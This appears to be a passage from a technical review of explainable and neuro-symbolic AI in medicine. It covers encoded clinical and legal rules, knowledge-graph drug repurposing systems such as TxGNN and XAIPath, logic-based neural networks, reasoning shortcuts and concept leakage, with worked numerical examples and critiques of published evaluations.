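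*Process Evaluation of the Digital Innovation in Pandemic Control (DIPC) Initiative* (Dörner, Arko-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) examined this work in Ghana, Malawi and Sierra Leone, using documents and 12 interviews. All three countries completed the second layer, and the workshops helped health officials agree on how clinics should work. But software developers found the results "too theoretical" to build from. Developers in Ghana and Malawi wrote many of the requirements directly into their countries' immunisation systems and skipped the machine-readable layer. No country got its systems to exchange data in the standard format during the project.

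If programmers skip that layer and write a vaccination interval directly into ordinary software, a nurse can no longer explain a reminder by tracing it to the WHO recommendation behind it. When the recommendation changes, someone also has to find and edit the code in each country.

### When the text is the right answer

Tax and benefit law has the same structure of general rules and exceptions. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language for such law, built on a version of default logic in which some defaults take priority over others. Its main example is the American tax rule for people who sell their home. In general, a seller who has owned and lived in the home for two of the past five years pays no tax on the first $250,000 of profit. A later paragraph raises the limit to $500,000 for certain married couples, and another cancels the exemption for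 anyone who used it on a different sale in the previous two years.

A couple with a profit of $400,000 would owe tax on $150,000 of it under the general rule, on none of it under the first exception, and on all of it under the second. In Catala, the code for each paragraph of the law sits beside the text, so a lawyer and a programmer can check them together. Merigoux and colleagues found a bug in the official French program for family benefits this way. Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2025), in *CUTECat*, later generated hundreds of thousands of test cases that covered every branch of Catala programs, including one for French housing benefits.

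Legal text still needs interpretation. *Catala*, an assessment by the legal research project COHUBICOL, points out that the people writing the code usually have no authority to decide what a law means, and that judges can later change its meaning. In its Catala project for income tax, the French tax authority (DGFiP) labels some questions "interpretation required" and others "validated", which means an official body has approved a reading.

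A program that translates a clinical guideline perfectly can still give bad advice, because the guideline summarises evidence that may be incomplete or wrong. A perfect program for the 2013 heart-failure guideline would leave out SGLT2 inhibitors, originally diabetes drugs, which later trials showed to help people with heart failure. Benefits programs are different because the law determines what people are owed, so a program that pays exactly what the law provides is correct even if the law is unfair. The heart-failure guideline's committee could explain what it meant by "or" in the rule about creatinine and eGFR, but it would need evidence from patients to determine whether a woman with an eGFR of 28 is better off taking the drug that rule covers.

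## Paths through knowledge graphs as explanations

Only 5–7% of rare diseases have an FDA-approved drug, according to *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024). Knowledge graphs are well suited to drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs. A graph that links drugs, genes and diseases can suggest a treatment that nobody has recorded, and can also supply a path of recorded facts from the drug to the disease. A pharmacologist can check each fact on the path. Even if all of them are true, the drug may fail, because they don't logically imply that it works.

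### Scoring a missing link

Link prediction means scoring triples that the graph doesn't contain. Given a disease, the program scores (*drug, treats, disease*) for every drug and ranks the drugs by score. To test it, researchers hide some known treatments and see how high the program ranks them. Hits@10 is the share of these hidden treatments that it ranks in the top ten.

One way to get a score is to mine the graph for rules. A program called AnyBURL does this by generalising from paths it finds in the graph. A typical rule might be:

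`IF drug targets gene AND gene is associated with disease THEN drug treats disease`

Suppose this pattern matches 200 pairs of a drug and a disease, and the graph records 50 of them as treatments. The rule's confidence is 50/200 = 0.25, which can serve as the score for a new pair that fits the pattern. The explanation is the rule plus the two facts that satisfied it. Unlike MYCIN's certainty factors, the number comes from counting, so anyone with the graph can reproduce it. However, the count treats the other 150 pairs as failures, and some may be treatments that are missing from the graph. If 30 of them work, the true figure is 80/200 = 0.4. *Reinforced Anytime Bottom Up Rule Learning for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2020) reports that some of AnyBURL's predictions were correct even though the data didn't include them.

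A graph neural network instead learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each entity. It repeatedly updates each vector using the vectors of the entity's neighbours, so a drug's vector comes to reflect its targets, then the diseases linked to those targets, and so on. To score a pair, TxGNN, the system that Huang and colleagues built, multiplies the two vectors and a set of weights for "treats" position by position, adds up the products to get *s*, and converts the sum into a probability:

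*p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)*

With made-up vectors of (2, 1) for the drug and (1, −1) for the disease, and weights of (1, 0.5), *s* is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and *p* is about 0.82. Nobody can tell from such numbers why the drug scored well, so explaining the score requires a separate method.

Mined rules can be competitive with graph neural networks. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita, 2025) reports results for Hetionet, a graph of more than 45,000 biomedical entities. The rule miner AnyBURL had a Hits@10 of 0.55, compared with 0.54 for the better of two graph neural networks.

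### How TxGNN works

TxGNN uses a version of PrimeKG with about 8 million links among 123,527 entities, including 7,957 drugs and 17,080 diseases. Of the diseases, 92% have no recorded treatment. The network first learns to predict all kinds of links, then focuses on links between drugs and diseases.

For a disease with no treatment, TxGNN borrows from similar diseases:

1. It lists the disease's direct neighbours in the graph: genes and proteins, symptoms, environmental exposures and other diseases.
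2. It counts how many of these neighbours each other disease shares, and picks the diseases with the most.
3. It averages their vectors, weighted by the number of shared neighbours. If two diseases share six and two neighbours, their weights are ¾ and ¼.
4. It mixes this average with the disease's own vector. The borrowed share is *0.7 × e^(−0.7n) + 0.2*, where *n* is the number of relevant links the disease already has. This gives 90% when *n* is 0, 55% when it is 1, and close to 20% for a well-documented disease.

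To test treatment predictions properly, researchers must hide every treatment for a disease, because otherwise a program can look for drugs that resemble the known ones. Hiding treatments at random can make a program look much better than it is. *Benchmarking the impact of data leakage on the performance of knowledge graph embedding models* (2026) reports that one model's Hits@10 was 0.46 on treatments hidden at random but 0.03 on a separate set of treatments for rare diseases. When Huang and colleagues hid all the treatments for randomly chosen diseases, TxGNN beat the best of eight other methods by 19% on AUPRC, a measure of how well a program ranks true treatments above false ones.

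TxGNN's explainer adapts the GraphMask method. A small additional network gives every link an importance score between 0 and 1, and masks links that score 0.5 or lower by replacing the information they carry with a neutral value. It is trained to mask as many links as possible while keeping the predictions close to the originals. The explainer shows the user the paths that the remaining links form between the disease and the drug.

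Huang and colleagues tested whether TxGNN's predictions depended on the surviving links, which on average made up 14.9% of the graph. With these links alone, TxGNN's AUPRC was 0.886, almost the same as the 0.890 with the whole graph. With only the other 85.1%, it fell to 0.628. This is good evidence of faithfulness, because the test changed which links the network could use. However, the result is an average over many predictions, so the few paths shown to a user may still leave out something that affected the prediction for a particular drug.

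One example concerns a rare disease called NSIAD, in which a mutation in the gene *AVPR2* makes the body retain too much water. TxGNN ranked amyl nitrite among its top five drugs for NSIAD, with the path:

`NSIAD – AVPR2 – congestive heart failure – NPR1 – amyl nitrite`

Huang and colleagues find this plausible, because the gene *NPR1* helps the body excrete water and the drug targets it.

### The user study

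Twelve people took part in the pilot evaluation: five doctors, five clinical researchers and two people with experience as pharmacists. Each judged 16 of TxGNN's predictions, 12 of which were correct, for a total of 192 judgements. For some predictions they saw the paths, and for the rest they saw only the drug and TxGNN's confidence score. Huang and colleagues varied the order and the conditions between participants.

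Participants' accuracy rose by 46% (*p* = 0.044) and their confidence by 49% (*p* = 0.004) with the paths. They also took longer, which suggests they were thinking about what they saw. Eleven of the twelve participants found the predictions and explanations valuable.

The gain in accuracy is hard to interpret because 12 of the 16 predictions were right. Accepting all 16 would have given 75% accuracy. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a rise of 46% means that participants without paths were right at most 68% of the time, worse than if they had accepted everything. They must have rejected some good predictions, so any explanation that made them more willing to agree could have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them spot the four wrong ones. A test with equal numbers of right and wrong predictions would separate these effects better.

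In *Enhancing link prediction in biomedical knowledge graphs with BioPathNet*, Hu, Oleshko and colleagues (2026) compared TxGNN with their own system, BioPathNet, in five disease areas. BioPathNet had a higher AUPRC for treatments in all five, by 6 to 23 percentage points, but for contraindications in only two. It learns a representation of the paths between a drug and a disease, so its explanations come more directly from the prediction than TxGNN's do. It ranks paths by how strongly a small change in each would affect the score. For acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, its predictions included bosutinib, a drug for another leukaemia. Researchers were already investigating bosutinib for this use. The top path ran through a subtype of the disease and the gene *BCR*.

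### Influence and mechanism

A path can be faithful to the network and still be wrong about the drug. In *From benchmark accuracy to pharmacological credibility*, Bertl and Sinno (2026) argue that links that influence a score do not necessarily describe a mechanism. The links may account for the prediction but get the direction of cause and effect wrong, involve a protein absent from the diseased tissue, or omit a side effect that would worsen the disease.

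The amyl nitrite path shows how this could happen. TxGNN's links have no direction, and the path would look the same if the drug blocked *NPR1* instead of stimulating it, although blocking it would presumably make water retention worse. The path doesn't show whether the gene is active in the right part of the body. It also omits that amyl nitrite lowers blood pressure, which some patients might not tolerate. A pharmacologist would probably think of all three problems but would have to look outside the path for the answers.

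Bertl and Sinno want each prediction to come with an "evidence chain" running from the drug to its target, then to a biological pathway, a change in the patient's body and a clinical outcome. They would judge each chain by whether the biology makes sense, how uncertain each link is, whether the chain survives small changes to the graph or model, and where each fact came from. They advise against combining these four criteria into one score, since a chain that fails badly on any of them deserves caution.

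A drug doesn't need such a chain to work. Bertl and Sinno bring up halicin, an antibiotic that a neural network picked out in 2020 with little explanation. It became credible because it killed several kinds of bacteria and worked in mice. This resembles the argument from lithium, and they answer that the need for a mechanism grows with what is at stake in acting on the prediction. A laboratory can cheaply screen a hundred unexplained candidates, but someone planning a trial needs to know which side effects to watch for. That seems reasonable, though they present no experiment showing that evidence chains lead to better choices, and they call for studies to test this.

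### Comparing paths with known mechanisms

Perdomo-Quinteiro, Guney and Belmonte-Hernández (2026) describe their system, XAIPath, in *Generating explainable hypotheses for drug repurposing with graph neural networks*. For a given drug and disease, XAIPath finds every path between them up to a set length. It then runs its neural network on each path without the rest of the graph and offers the highest-scoring path as the best explanation. They tested XAIPath using DrugMechDB, a database in which curators have written out, step by step, how drugs act on diseases.

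The evaluation of XAIPath began with 464 of the database's 4,846 mechanisms, each with at most four entities and some adapted to fit the graph. The method was applied to 341 of these, but the graph contained only 82 of the 341. XAIPath ranked the curated mechanism first for 52% of the 82, or about 43. That is a good result, since a drug and a disease can have hundreds of paths between them, but it covers only cases where the graph contained the curated mechanism.

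A faster version removes entities with more than 1,000 neighbours and groups similar paths before scoring them. It ranked the curated mechanism first 71% of the time, but it could evaluate only 62 of the mechanisms, and the basic version scored 70% on the same 62. Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues credit the 71% to better ranking, but nearly all of the apparent improvement came from dropping mechanisms that the basic version had got wrong. The main benefit of the faster version was that it ran almost four times as fast.

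Some of XAIPath's top explanations for new predictions describe no mechanism. One is essentially that two drugs treat the same condition and one of them also treats a second, so the other might too. Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues could see no biological logic in the path for capecitabine, a cancer drug that the system proposed for the muscle disease DMD.

### Keeping programs off the shortcuts

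DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024) investigated why programs favour such paths. Their system, *MARS*, predicts which biological process a drug will affect, using a graph of 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 processes. It learns to walk from the drug to the process in at most four steps. It is rewarded for reaching the right process, with a bonus if its route fits one of six patterns that a real mechanism could follow. In one pattern, the drug increases the activity of a protein, which interacts with a second protein, which takes part in the process. MARS also learns a weight for each pattern, showing how useful that pattern was.

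At first, most of the successful paths didn't fit any of the patterns. They went through a second drug. If both drugs affect one process and the second drug also affects another, the first probably does too. This can be a good guess for a familiar drug, but it doesn't explain how the drug works, and it doesn't help with a new compound whose effects nobody has recorded.

The learned weights were low for patterns with several protein interactions in a row, although these interactions made up 90% of the graph. DeLong and colleagues then shuffled the links so that each entity kept the same number of links but had different partners. This removed most of the biological information from the graph, yet accuracy hardly changed, which showed that the program had been relying largely on how many links each entity had. It did better by avoiding protein interactions than by searching through them for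 a mechanism.

To fix this, DeLong and colleagues cut the protein interactions from about 87,000 to 10,000, starting with those between the most connected proteins. MARS then mostly followed the mechanistic patterns, and shuffling the links sharply reduced its accuracy. It also recovered all 33 DrugMechDB mechanisms in its test set. This test is easier than XAIPath's, because MARS makes 50 attempts at each pair and the team had dropped test pairs that the trimming left without a short enough route. However, MARS ranked the right process first in 23% of tests, against 34% for MINERVA, an older program that walks through the graph without any patterns to guide it. The 77,000 discarded interactions probably also include parts of real mechanisms.

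DeLong and colleagues also repeated an experiment with PoLo, an earlier system that rewarded certain rules. One rule was that drugs with a shared side effect may treat the same disease. PoLo used this route more than any other, which its developers took as a sign that the rule was guiding it. But when DeLong and colleagues removed the rule, PoLo did just as well and still used the same route most often, so the rule had described the program's behavior without causing it.

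REx, the system that Nunes and colleagues developed, rewards specific paths instead of specifying what a mechanism should look like. Their example of an unhelpful path is that sunitinib is an anticancer drug, anticancer drugs treat cancer, and renal cancer is a cancer. Every step is true, but the path would fit any other anticancer drug equally well. REx multiplies the reward for reaching the disease by the average "information content" of the path, which is higher for entities with fewer links:

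*information content = −log(links of the entity / links in the graph)*

In a graph with a million links, a general concept with 10,000 links scores 2 and a gene with 10 links scores 5, using base-10 logarithms. REx also ends each path as soon as it reaches the disease, which keeps the paths short.

Two life sciences graduates rated ten of REx's explanations alongside MINERVA's and preferred REx's overall in all ten cases. But a specific path doesn't necessarily describe a mechanism. REx's explanation for using vincristine against blood cancer includes hearing loss, a side effect the drug shares with a related one. The formula can also penalise the right answer. Allemailem, Almatroudi and Alnajim (2026), in *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, point out that some highly connected proteins, such as p53, are central to whether cells survive. Others have many links mainly because scientists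 have studied them a lot, and the graph alone doesn't show which are which.

### Missing links

XAIPath could not find some mechanisms, which shows how much a graph may lack. When the true path is missing, a program of this kind still returns the highest-scoring alternative, and the explanation does not indicate that it is a substitute. With REx, the more common problem may be finding no path at all. Nunes and colleagues are unsure how often this happens because the graph is incomplete and how often because there is no evidence to find.

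Perdomo-Quinteiro and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect on explanations. For 100 drug-disease pairs, they randomly removed 10% of the graph's other entities, and the top explanation stayed the same 98% of the time. When they instead removed 10% of the links and added as many new ones, leaving the drugs' own links in place, only 63% of the explanations were unchanged. The new paths usually contained the same types of entity as the old ones, but the overlap in actual entities was only 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. They take this as a sign that the explanations largely kept their meaning, but for someone planning an experiment, replacing one gene with another changes the hypothesis. The test also mixed missing links with false ones, so it doesn't isolate the harm from missing links.

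When links are missing from a graph, a model's predictions may hold up better than its explanations. BioPathNet's accuracy in predicting treatments declined only when Hu and colleagues randomly deleted at least half of the links in its background graph. Biomedical graphs contain a lot of redundancy, so a network can often reach the same drug by another route. If XAIPath can also do this, losing links could change the reasons for a ranking without changing the ranking.

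Gaps in real knowledge graphs are concentrated around rare diseases and little-studied genes, where drug repurposing could help most. Training can make this worse by treating unrecorded treatments as false, much like the closed-world reading of a missing test result. For every known treatment, XAIPath's network was also trained on a drug-disease pair that the graph did not link, as an example of a drug that doesn't work. Some of those pairs may be undiscovered treatments.

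DrugMechDB has gaps too, so a path that doesn't match it may still be correct. Allemailem and colleagues recommend matching the experiment to the claim, such as by testing whether the drug binds to the proposed protein inside cells. For amyl nitrite, this test could confirm the link to *NPR1*, but it wouldn't show that the drug helps people with NSIAD.

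## Neural networks combined with logical rules

A knowledge graph starts from facts that somebody has already recorded. A chest X-ray is only a grid of pixels, so a neural network has to find the medical facts in it before a rule can use them. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues give a simplified rule for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs:

`IF heart enlarged (A) AND diaphragm obscured (B) THEN pleural effusion (C)`

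Fluid can hide the outline of the diaphragm, the muscle below the lungs. Effusions often occur in people with a normal heart, so no radiologist would rely on this rule alone.

Suppose a network scores one X-ray at 0.9 for an enlarged heart, 0.8 for an obscured diaphragm and 0.3 for effusion. The first two findings are probably present, and under the rule they together imply an effusion, so the low effusion score conflicts with the rule. Three well-known methods handle this conflict differently.

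### Three ways to use one rule

A Logic Tensor Network turns the rule into a number that training can raise. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, replace "and" and "if" with arithmetic on truth values between 0 and 1. In the version called product logic, these are:

*a AND b = ab*

*IF a THEN b = 1 − a + ab*

For our X-ray, "A and B" has a truth value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the whole rule has

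*1 − 0.72 + 0.72 × 0.3 = 0.496*

A value of 1 would mean that the X-ray fully satisfies the rule. Training adjusts the network's parameters to bring the value closer to 1, usually while also fitting the known diagnoses.

Raising the effusion score by 0.01 adds 0.0072 to the rule's truth value. Lowering the heart score by 0.01 adds 0.0056, and lowering the diaphragm score by the same amount adds 0.0063. Training therefore pushes all three scores at once, raising the one for effusion and making the network less sure of the heart and diaphragm findings. Lowering the "if" side of a rule often helps, and *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (2020) reports that it produced much of the useful learning in experiments on handwritten digits. But if our patient really has both findings, lowering their scores makes them less accurate.

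The rule also counts as fully true for anyone without the findings. Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three cases, which could be patients. One case doesn't meet the rule's condition and scores 0.2 for the conclusion. The other two meet it and score 0.7 and 0.8. The rule's average truth value is 0.83 over all three cases but 0.75 over the two it applies to. A rule about a rare combination of findings could therefore score close to 1 while failing for most of the patients who have that combination. Badreddine and colleagues allow the average to leave out cases that don't meet the condition, but this requires certainty about which cases do.

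DeepProbLog, which Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) present in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, doesn't let the network score the effusion at all. The network supplies probabilities for the two findings, and a logic program calculates the rest:

1. It considers every combination of findings, called a possible world. Both findings have a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, the heart alone 0.18, the diaphragm alone 0.08, and neither 0.02.
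2. It applies the rule in each world. Effusion follows only in the world with both findings.
3. It adds up the probabilities of the worlds with an effusion, which here gives 0.72.

DeepProbLog counts shared evidence only once. Suppose a second rule infers effusion from an enlarged heart and a third finding, which has a probability of 0.5. The two rules separately give 0.72 and 0.45. MYCIN's formula would combine these into about 0.85, counting the enlarged heart twice, while DeepProbLog gives 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.81. But DeepProbLog treats the basic findings as independent. If a blurred image makes the network wrong about both of the first rule's findings together, the true probability of having both could be as high as 0.8 instead of 0.72.

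An incomplete rule can distort what the network learns. With only the X-ray rule, the program can't conclude that a patient has an effusion and a normal heart. If the training data include such a patient, the network can fit the diagnosis only by raising its score for an enlarged heart.

A Logical Neural Network is built out of the rules themselves. In *Logical Neural Networks*, Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020) assign one neuron to each statement and one to each "and", "or" or "if". The neuron for "and" computes

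*β − w₁(1 − a) − w₂(1 − b)*

and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. Training sets β and the two weights, within limits that keep the neuron behaving like "and". If all three are 1, our X-ray gets 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the diaphragm's weight is 2, doubt about the diaphragm counts double and the result is 0.5. After training, a person can read the weights back as a rule that shows how much each condition matters.

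Each neuron holds a lower and an upper bound on a truth value. A finding that nobody has looked for can have bounds of 0 and 1, which distinguishes "unknown" from "false". If the rule "A and B imply effusion" is certain and the truth value of "A and B" is at least 0.7, then the value for effusion must also be at least 0.7. If another source gives effusion an upper bound of 0.3, the bounds cross, which signals a contradiction.

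| Method | Result for the X-ray | Does the rule hold for a new patient? |
|---|---|---|
| Logic Tensor Network | the rule is 0.496 true | not necessarily |
| DeepProbLog | effusion has a probability of 0.72 | yes, as written |
| Logical Neural Network | "A and B" is 0.7 true | yes, but with the weights that training chose |

Only DeepProbLog guarantees that a rule holds at run time exactly as its author wrote it. Developers can restrict a Logical Neural Network to follow ordinary logic when its inputs are clearly true or false, but if they let training change the weights, the rule it applies may differ slightly from the one a doctor approved. A Logic Tensor Network normally uses the rule only during training, so it can still break the rule for a new patient. A hospital could calculate the rule's truth value for each new patient and flag low values. *Explainable multimodal AI and neuro-symbolic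 clinical decision support system* describes an eye-care system that works roughly this way, checking facts that a language model extracted from clinical text.

The rules can also come from the network. In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) extract a small set of rules from a trained clinical classifier and build a new network with those rules fixed. Unlike a surrogate, the new network makes the predictions itself, so its rules are faithful to how it predicts. The rules can still reflect misleading correlations, such as the one between asthma and fewer deaths from pneumonia.

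### What rules have added in medical studies

In *Explainable Diagnosis Prediction through Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) used Logical Neural Networks to predict diabetes in a dataset of 768 Pima women. They wrote five rules and learned the weights and thresholds through training. One of the two most accurate rules predicts diabetes if family history and age are both high, or if six other measurements, including glucose and body mass index, are all high. It correctly classified 80.5% of the women in the test set, compared with 77.0% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It identified 33 of the 55 women with diabetes in that set (60%).

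The rule's lead over the random forest is weak evidence that it is more accurate. The test set was a fifth of the data, or 154 women, so a difference of 3.6 percentage points is five or six people. The two models also may not have had the same test set. The rule's 80.52% is 124 out of 154, but the random forest's 76.95% doesn't match any whole number out of 154. It does match 591 out of 768, the size of the full dataset. The rule was also the best of five, so its accuracy is probably slightly overstated. The worst of the five, which required a strong family history, high insulin and greater age together, found about 2 of the 55 women with diabetes.

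Lu and colleagues consider the learned thresholds an advantage because doctors can inspect them. But a condition printed as "glucose > θ" isn't a cutoff. The model computes

*f × σ(f − θ)*

where *f* is glucose on a scale from 0 to 1 and σ is a smooth S-shaped curve. With θ at 0.5, a woman at 0.49 gets 0.244 and a woman at 0.51 gets 0.256, so almost nothing changes at the threshold. The thresholds also depend on the rest of the rule. Lu and colleagues note that learned glucose thresholds were often below the median for the dataset, and they suggest that this compensates for how strict it is to require many conditions at once. A doctor who read such a number as a medical cutoff for glucose would be mistaken.

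*A Logic Tensor Network-Based Neurosymbolic Framework for Explainable Diabetes Prediction* also reports better accuracy than traditional models. But Singh (2026) points out in *NSIDDx* that diabetes models based on Logical Neural Networks apply fixed rules to small tables of numbers and can't process clinical notes.

Rules should help most where data are scarce. Mertens, Pfister and Höhme (2026), in *Knowledge-injection for small-cohort medical image learning*, tested this with a small network that predicted cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) from MRI scans of 19 patients. They used medical knowledge in three ways: to choose the network's input measurements, to penalise violations of clinical rules during training, and to create difficult training examples based on those rules. Choosing the measurements helped consistently. The two uses of the rules brought only small gains, which varied greatly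 with the choice of test patients. Such variation is unsurprising with so few patients. In a test group of four, for example, a single patient would change the accuracy by 25 percentage points.

Other results are more encouraging. *Encoding Discordance in the Alzheimer's Disease A/T/N Framework* reports that models with probabilistic rules predicted new cases of Alzheimer's disease better than purely data-driven models. In *Graph–Neurosymbolic Neural Networks for Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support*, Akande, Misra and colleagues (2026) built rules into a network for two large sets of hospital records. They describe its predictions as "competitive" and say it broke the rules substantially less often. The main benefit of rules may well be that outputs contradict medical knowledge less often, even if they aren't right more often. Stan and colleagues, who reviewed 273 studies, recommend reporting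 how well a system satisfies its rules alongside its accuracy, which would make this benefit easier to see.

### Right diagnoses from the wrong findings

The "glucose" column in the diabetes table contains glucose measurements, but "enlarged heart" in the X-ray system is just the name a programmer gave to one of the network's outputs. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) points out that people expect such names to reflect what the outputs mean, although the model may have learned something completely different. Concept grounding is the match between an output and the real finding its label names.

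Suppose the training data include the diagnosis for each X-ray but not the findings. The network could then learn to swap them:

| Heart enlarged | Diaphragm obscured | Findings the network reports | Effusion, by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | both | yes |
| yes | no | obscured diaphragm only | no |
| no | yes | enlarged heart only | no |
| no | no | neither | no |

The swap doesn't change the diagnosis in any row, but every explanation misrepresents the evidence. In the middle rows, the reported findings are false. In the first row, they are true, but the score for an enlarged heart is high because of the diaphragm. A doctor who checked only the patients diagnosed with effusion would find nothing wrong with the reported findings.

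This is a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) defines it as a case where a network fits the training labels as well as possible but its concepts don't match the true ones. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) link shortcuts formally to the optima of the loss function, the quantity that training minimises. A shortcut can therefore minimise the loss as well as the correct concepts do, in which case longer training does not push the network towards the correct ones.

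The swap is one of many shortcuts that satisfy the X-ray rule. For a patient with both findings, the network has to report both. For each of the other three combinations, it can report any of the three that don't imply an effusion. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 consistent ways of reporting the findings, and only one is correct. One of the other 26 is to always report an enlarged heart and to report an obscured diaphragm exactly when there is an effusion.

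Four conditions together make shortcuts possible:

- The rule gives the same diagnosis for different combinations of findings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the fact that exchanging A and B leaves "A and B" unchanged.
- The training cases don't include any that would expose the error.
- Training rewards only the correct diagnosis.
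- The network is flexible enough to compute the wrong concepts. If one network received only the part of the image around the heart, and another only the part around the diaphragm, they would have much less opportunity to swap the two.

The digit experiments of Manhaeve and colleagues show that labels for the final answer are sometimes enough to teach a network the concepts behind it. Their network was trained on pairs of handwritten digits labelled only with the sum, and it learned to recognise digits well enough to add longer numbers without more training. The full range of sums allows only one reading of the digits, because 0 + 0 = 0 identifies the zero, 0 + 1 = 1 then identifies the one, and so on. If the only training sums were 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, a network could read 0 as 1, 1 as 0 and 2 as 1, and still get both right. It would then calculate 0 × 2 as 1 × 1 and answer 1 instead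 of 0. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* reports that concepts learned through such shortcuts fail at multiplication and at sums with other digits.

DeepProbLog's guarantee doesn't prevent any of this, because it covers only the step from findings to diagnosis. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) makes the same point about every method that trains only for correct final labels. The damage may appear only when someone reuses a concept. If a hospital added a rule that patients with an enlarged heart need a heart ultrasound, the swapped network would refer patients with an obscured diaphragm for the scan and miss those whose only finding is an enlarged heart.

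### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model first scores a list of named findings and then makes its diagnosis from those scores alone. Developers usually train it on images in which experts have labelled the findings, so the score for one finding is unlikely to track a different one instead. The explanation can still be misleading if the scores also carry information that their names don't suggest, a problem called information leakage.

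A network might score "enlarged heart" at 0.9 for people who also have an effusion and at 0.8 for people who don't. A doctor would read both scores as "yes", but the part that makes the diagnosis can learn to treat anything above 0.85 as a sign of an effusion. The heart score then carries hidden information from elsewhere in the image. Leakage is a particular risk when developers train the two parts together, because training then adjusts the first part to pass on anything that improves the diagnosis.

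In *NeRD*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared such models on two test sets of skin images. The models sorted 395 images from Derm7pt into melanoma and other conditions, and 644 images from Fitzpatrick17k into benign and malignant. NeRD is the researchers' own system.

| Model | Derm7pt: diagnosis | Derm7pt: findings | Fitzpatrick17k: diagnosis | Fitzpatrick17k: findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
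| Opaque network | 81.8% | – | 88.0% | – |
| Bottleneck, parts trained together | 79.5% | 75.0% | 88.4% | 79.7% |
| Bottleneck, findings trained first | 79.0% | 78.8% | 76.9% | 91.6% |
| NeRD | 80.8% | 76.8% | 88.7% | 94.1% |

Training the two parts together improved the diagnoses but made the findings less accurate, especially on Fitzpatrick17k. Leakage could explain this pattern, but so could the ordinary difficulty of training for two goals at once, and the study didn't measure leakage directly.

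The accuracy figures for findings also look better than they are. An average Fitzpatrick17k image has only about 3 of the 32 listed findings, so a bottleneck model that predicted "absent" for every finding would be right about 91% of the time. On Derm7pt, where 7 of the 28 possible values apply to each image, it would score 75%. NeRD's figures cover only the findings in its output, usually about six per image, so they aren't directly comparable with those of bottleneck models.

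Developers can test for leakage by replacing the scores with the true findings, coded as ones and zeros. If the diagnoses get worse, the model was probably relying on information in the scores beyond the findings themselves. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the diagnosis prevents this kind of leakage. However, the model then treats an uncertain score of 0.55 the same as a confident 0.95, and its accuracy can fall if the listed findings don't contain enough information to make the diagnosis.

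### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for shortcuts is to label the findings. A few X-rays labelled as showing only an enlarged heart would count against a model that swaps that finding with another. But labelling 32 findings in each of Fitzpatrick17k's 2,253 training images takes about 72,000 judgements, and doctors don't always agree on whether a finding is present.

Training on several tasks at once can achieve some of the same effect with labels that hospitals already have. For example, a hospital might order a heart ultrasound for exactly those patients whose heart is enlarged. A network that also has to predict these orders must report the heart correctly in every case, which leaves only 4 of the 27 ways of reporting the findings. A third task that depended only on the diaphragm would leave just the correct one. Real orders don't follow such an exact rule, and the extra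 tasks help only if their rules use the findings differently. The network also needs to train on the tasks together. In *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, DeepProbLog learned good concepts for one task but quickly lost them when it was trained on a second, because a shortcut fitted both.

Developers can also try to make the system show when it is unsure of its concepts. They train several networks that all diagnose well, and encourage them to report different findings. For a patient with only an enlarged heart, some might report the heart and others the diaphragm, and a doctor who sees them disagree would know not to trust either finding. Training several networks takes more computation, and the doctor still can't tell which one is right. If all the networks learned the same shortcut, they won't disagree, and the doctor gets no warning. If one network reports only the heart and another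 only the diaphragm, averaging their findings gives each finding a probability of 0.5. DeepProbLog would then calculate a 25% chance of effusion, although both networks had ruled it out. Averaging their diagnoses instead avoids this.

Experts can correct the concepts after training. Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues describe work by Ngan and colleagues, who extracted rules from networks trained on chest X-rays and showed them to clinicians. The clinicians could change the rules to build an alternative model that used only medically meaningful concepts. The groups of image filters behind the rules carried information that the networks needed, but heat maps of those filters didn't reliably show medically relevant regions unless experts had defined the regions.

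NeRD reduces the number of findings that an expert has to check. It learns logical rules from labelled skin images. For each training image, it keeps the rules that hold, removes redundant findings, and writes the rest as a short explanation ending in the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues used these explanations to train Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model that handles images and text. The trained model writes its own findings and diagnosis for a new image, so the rules affect its answer only through training.

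One experiment imitated a doctor's corrections on the 73 Derm7pt test images in which NeRD had both the diagnosis and at least one finding wrong. The wrong findings were replaced with the dataset's labels, and the model diagnosed the images again. With an average of 2.26 corrections per image, NeRD made 20 more correct diagnoses, which raised its accuracy over the whole test set from 80.8% to 85.8%. A bottleneck model needed an average of 6.56 corrections per image across 82 images and made 16 more correct diagnoses.

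More than 50 of NeRD's 73 wrong diagnoses stayed wrong after every error in the explanation's findings was corrected. Either those findings weren't enough to determine the diagnosis, or the model didn't follow them. The experiment also corrected findings only for images with a wrong diagnosis, which a doctor in a clinic couldn't identify in advance, so it doesn't show how often correcting a finding would turn a right diagnosis into a wrong one.

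## Language models checked by rules and knowledge graphs

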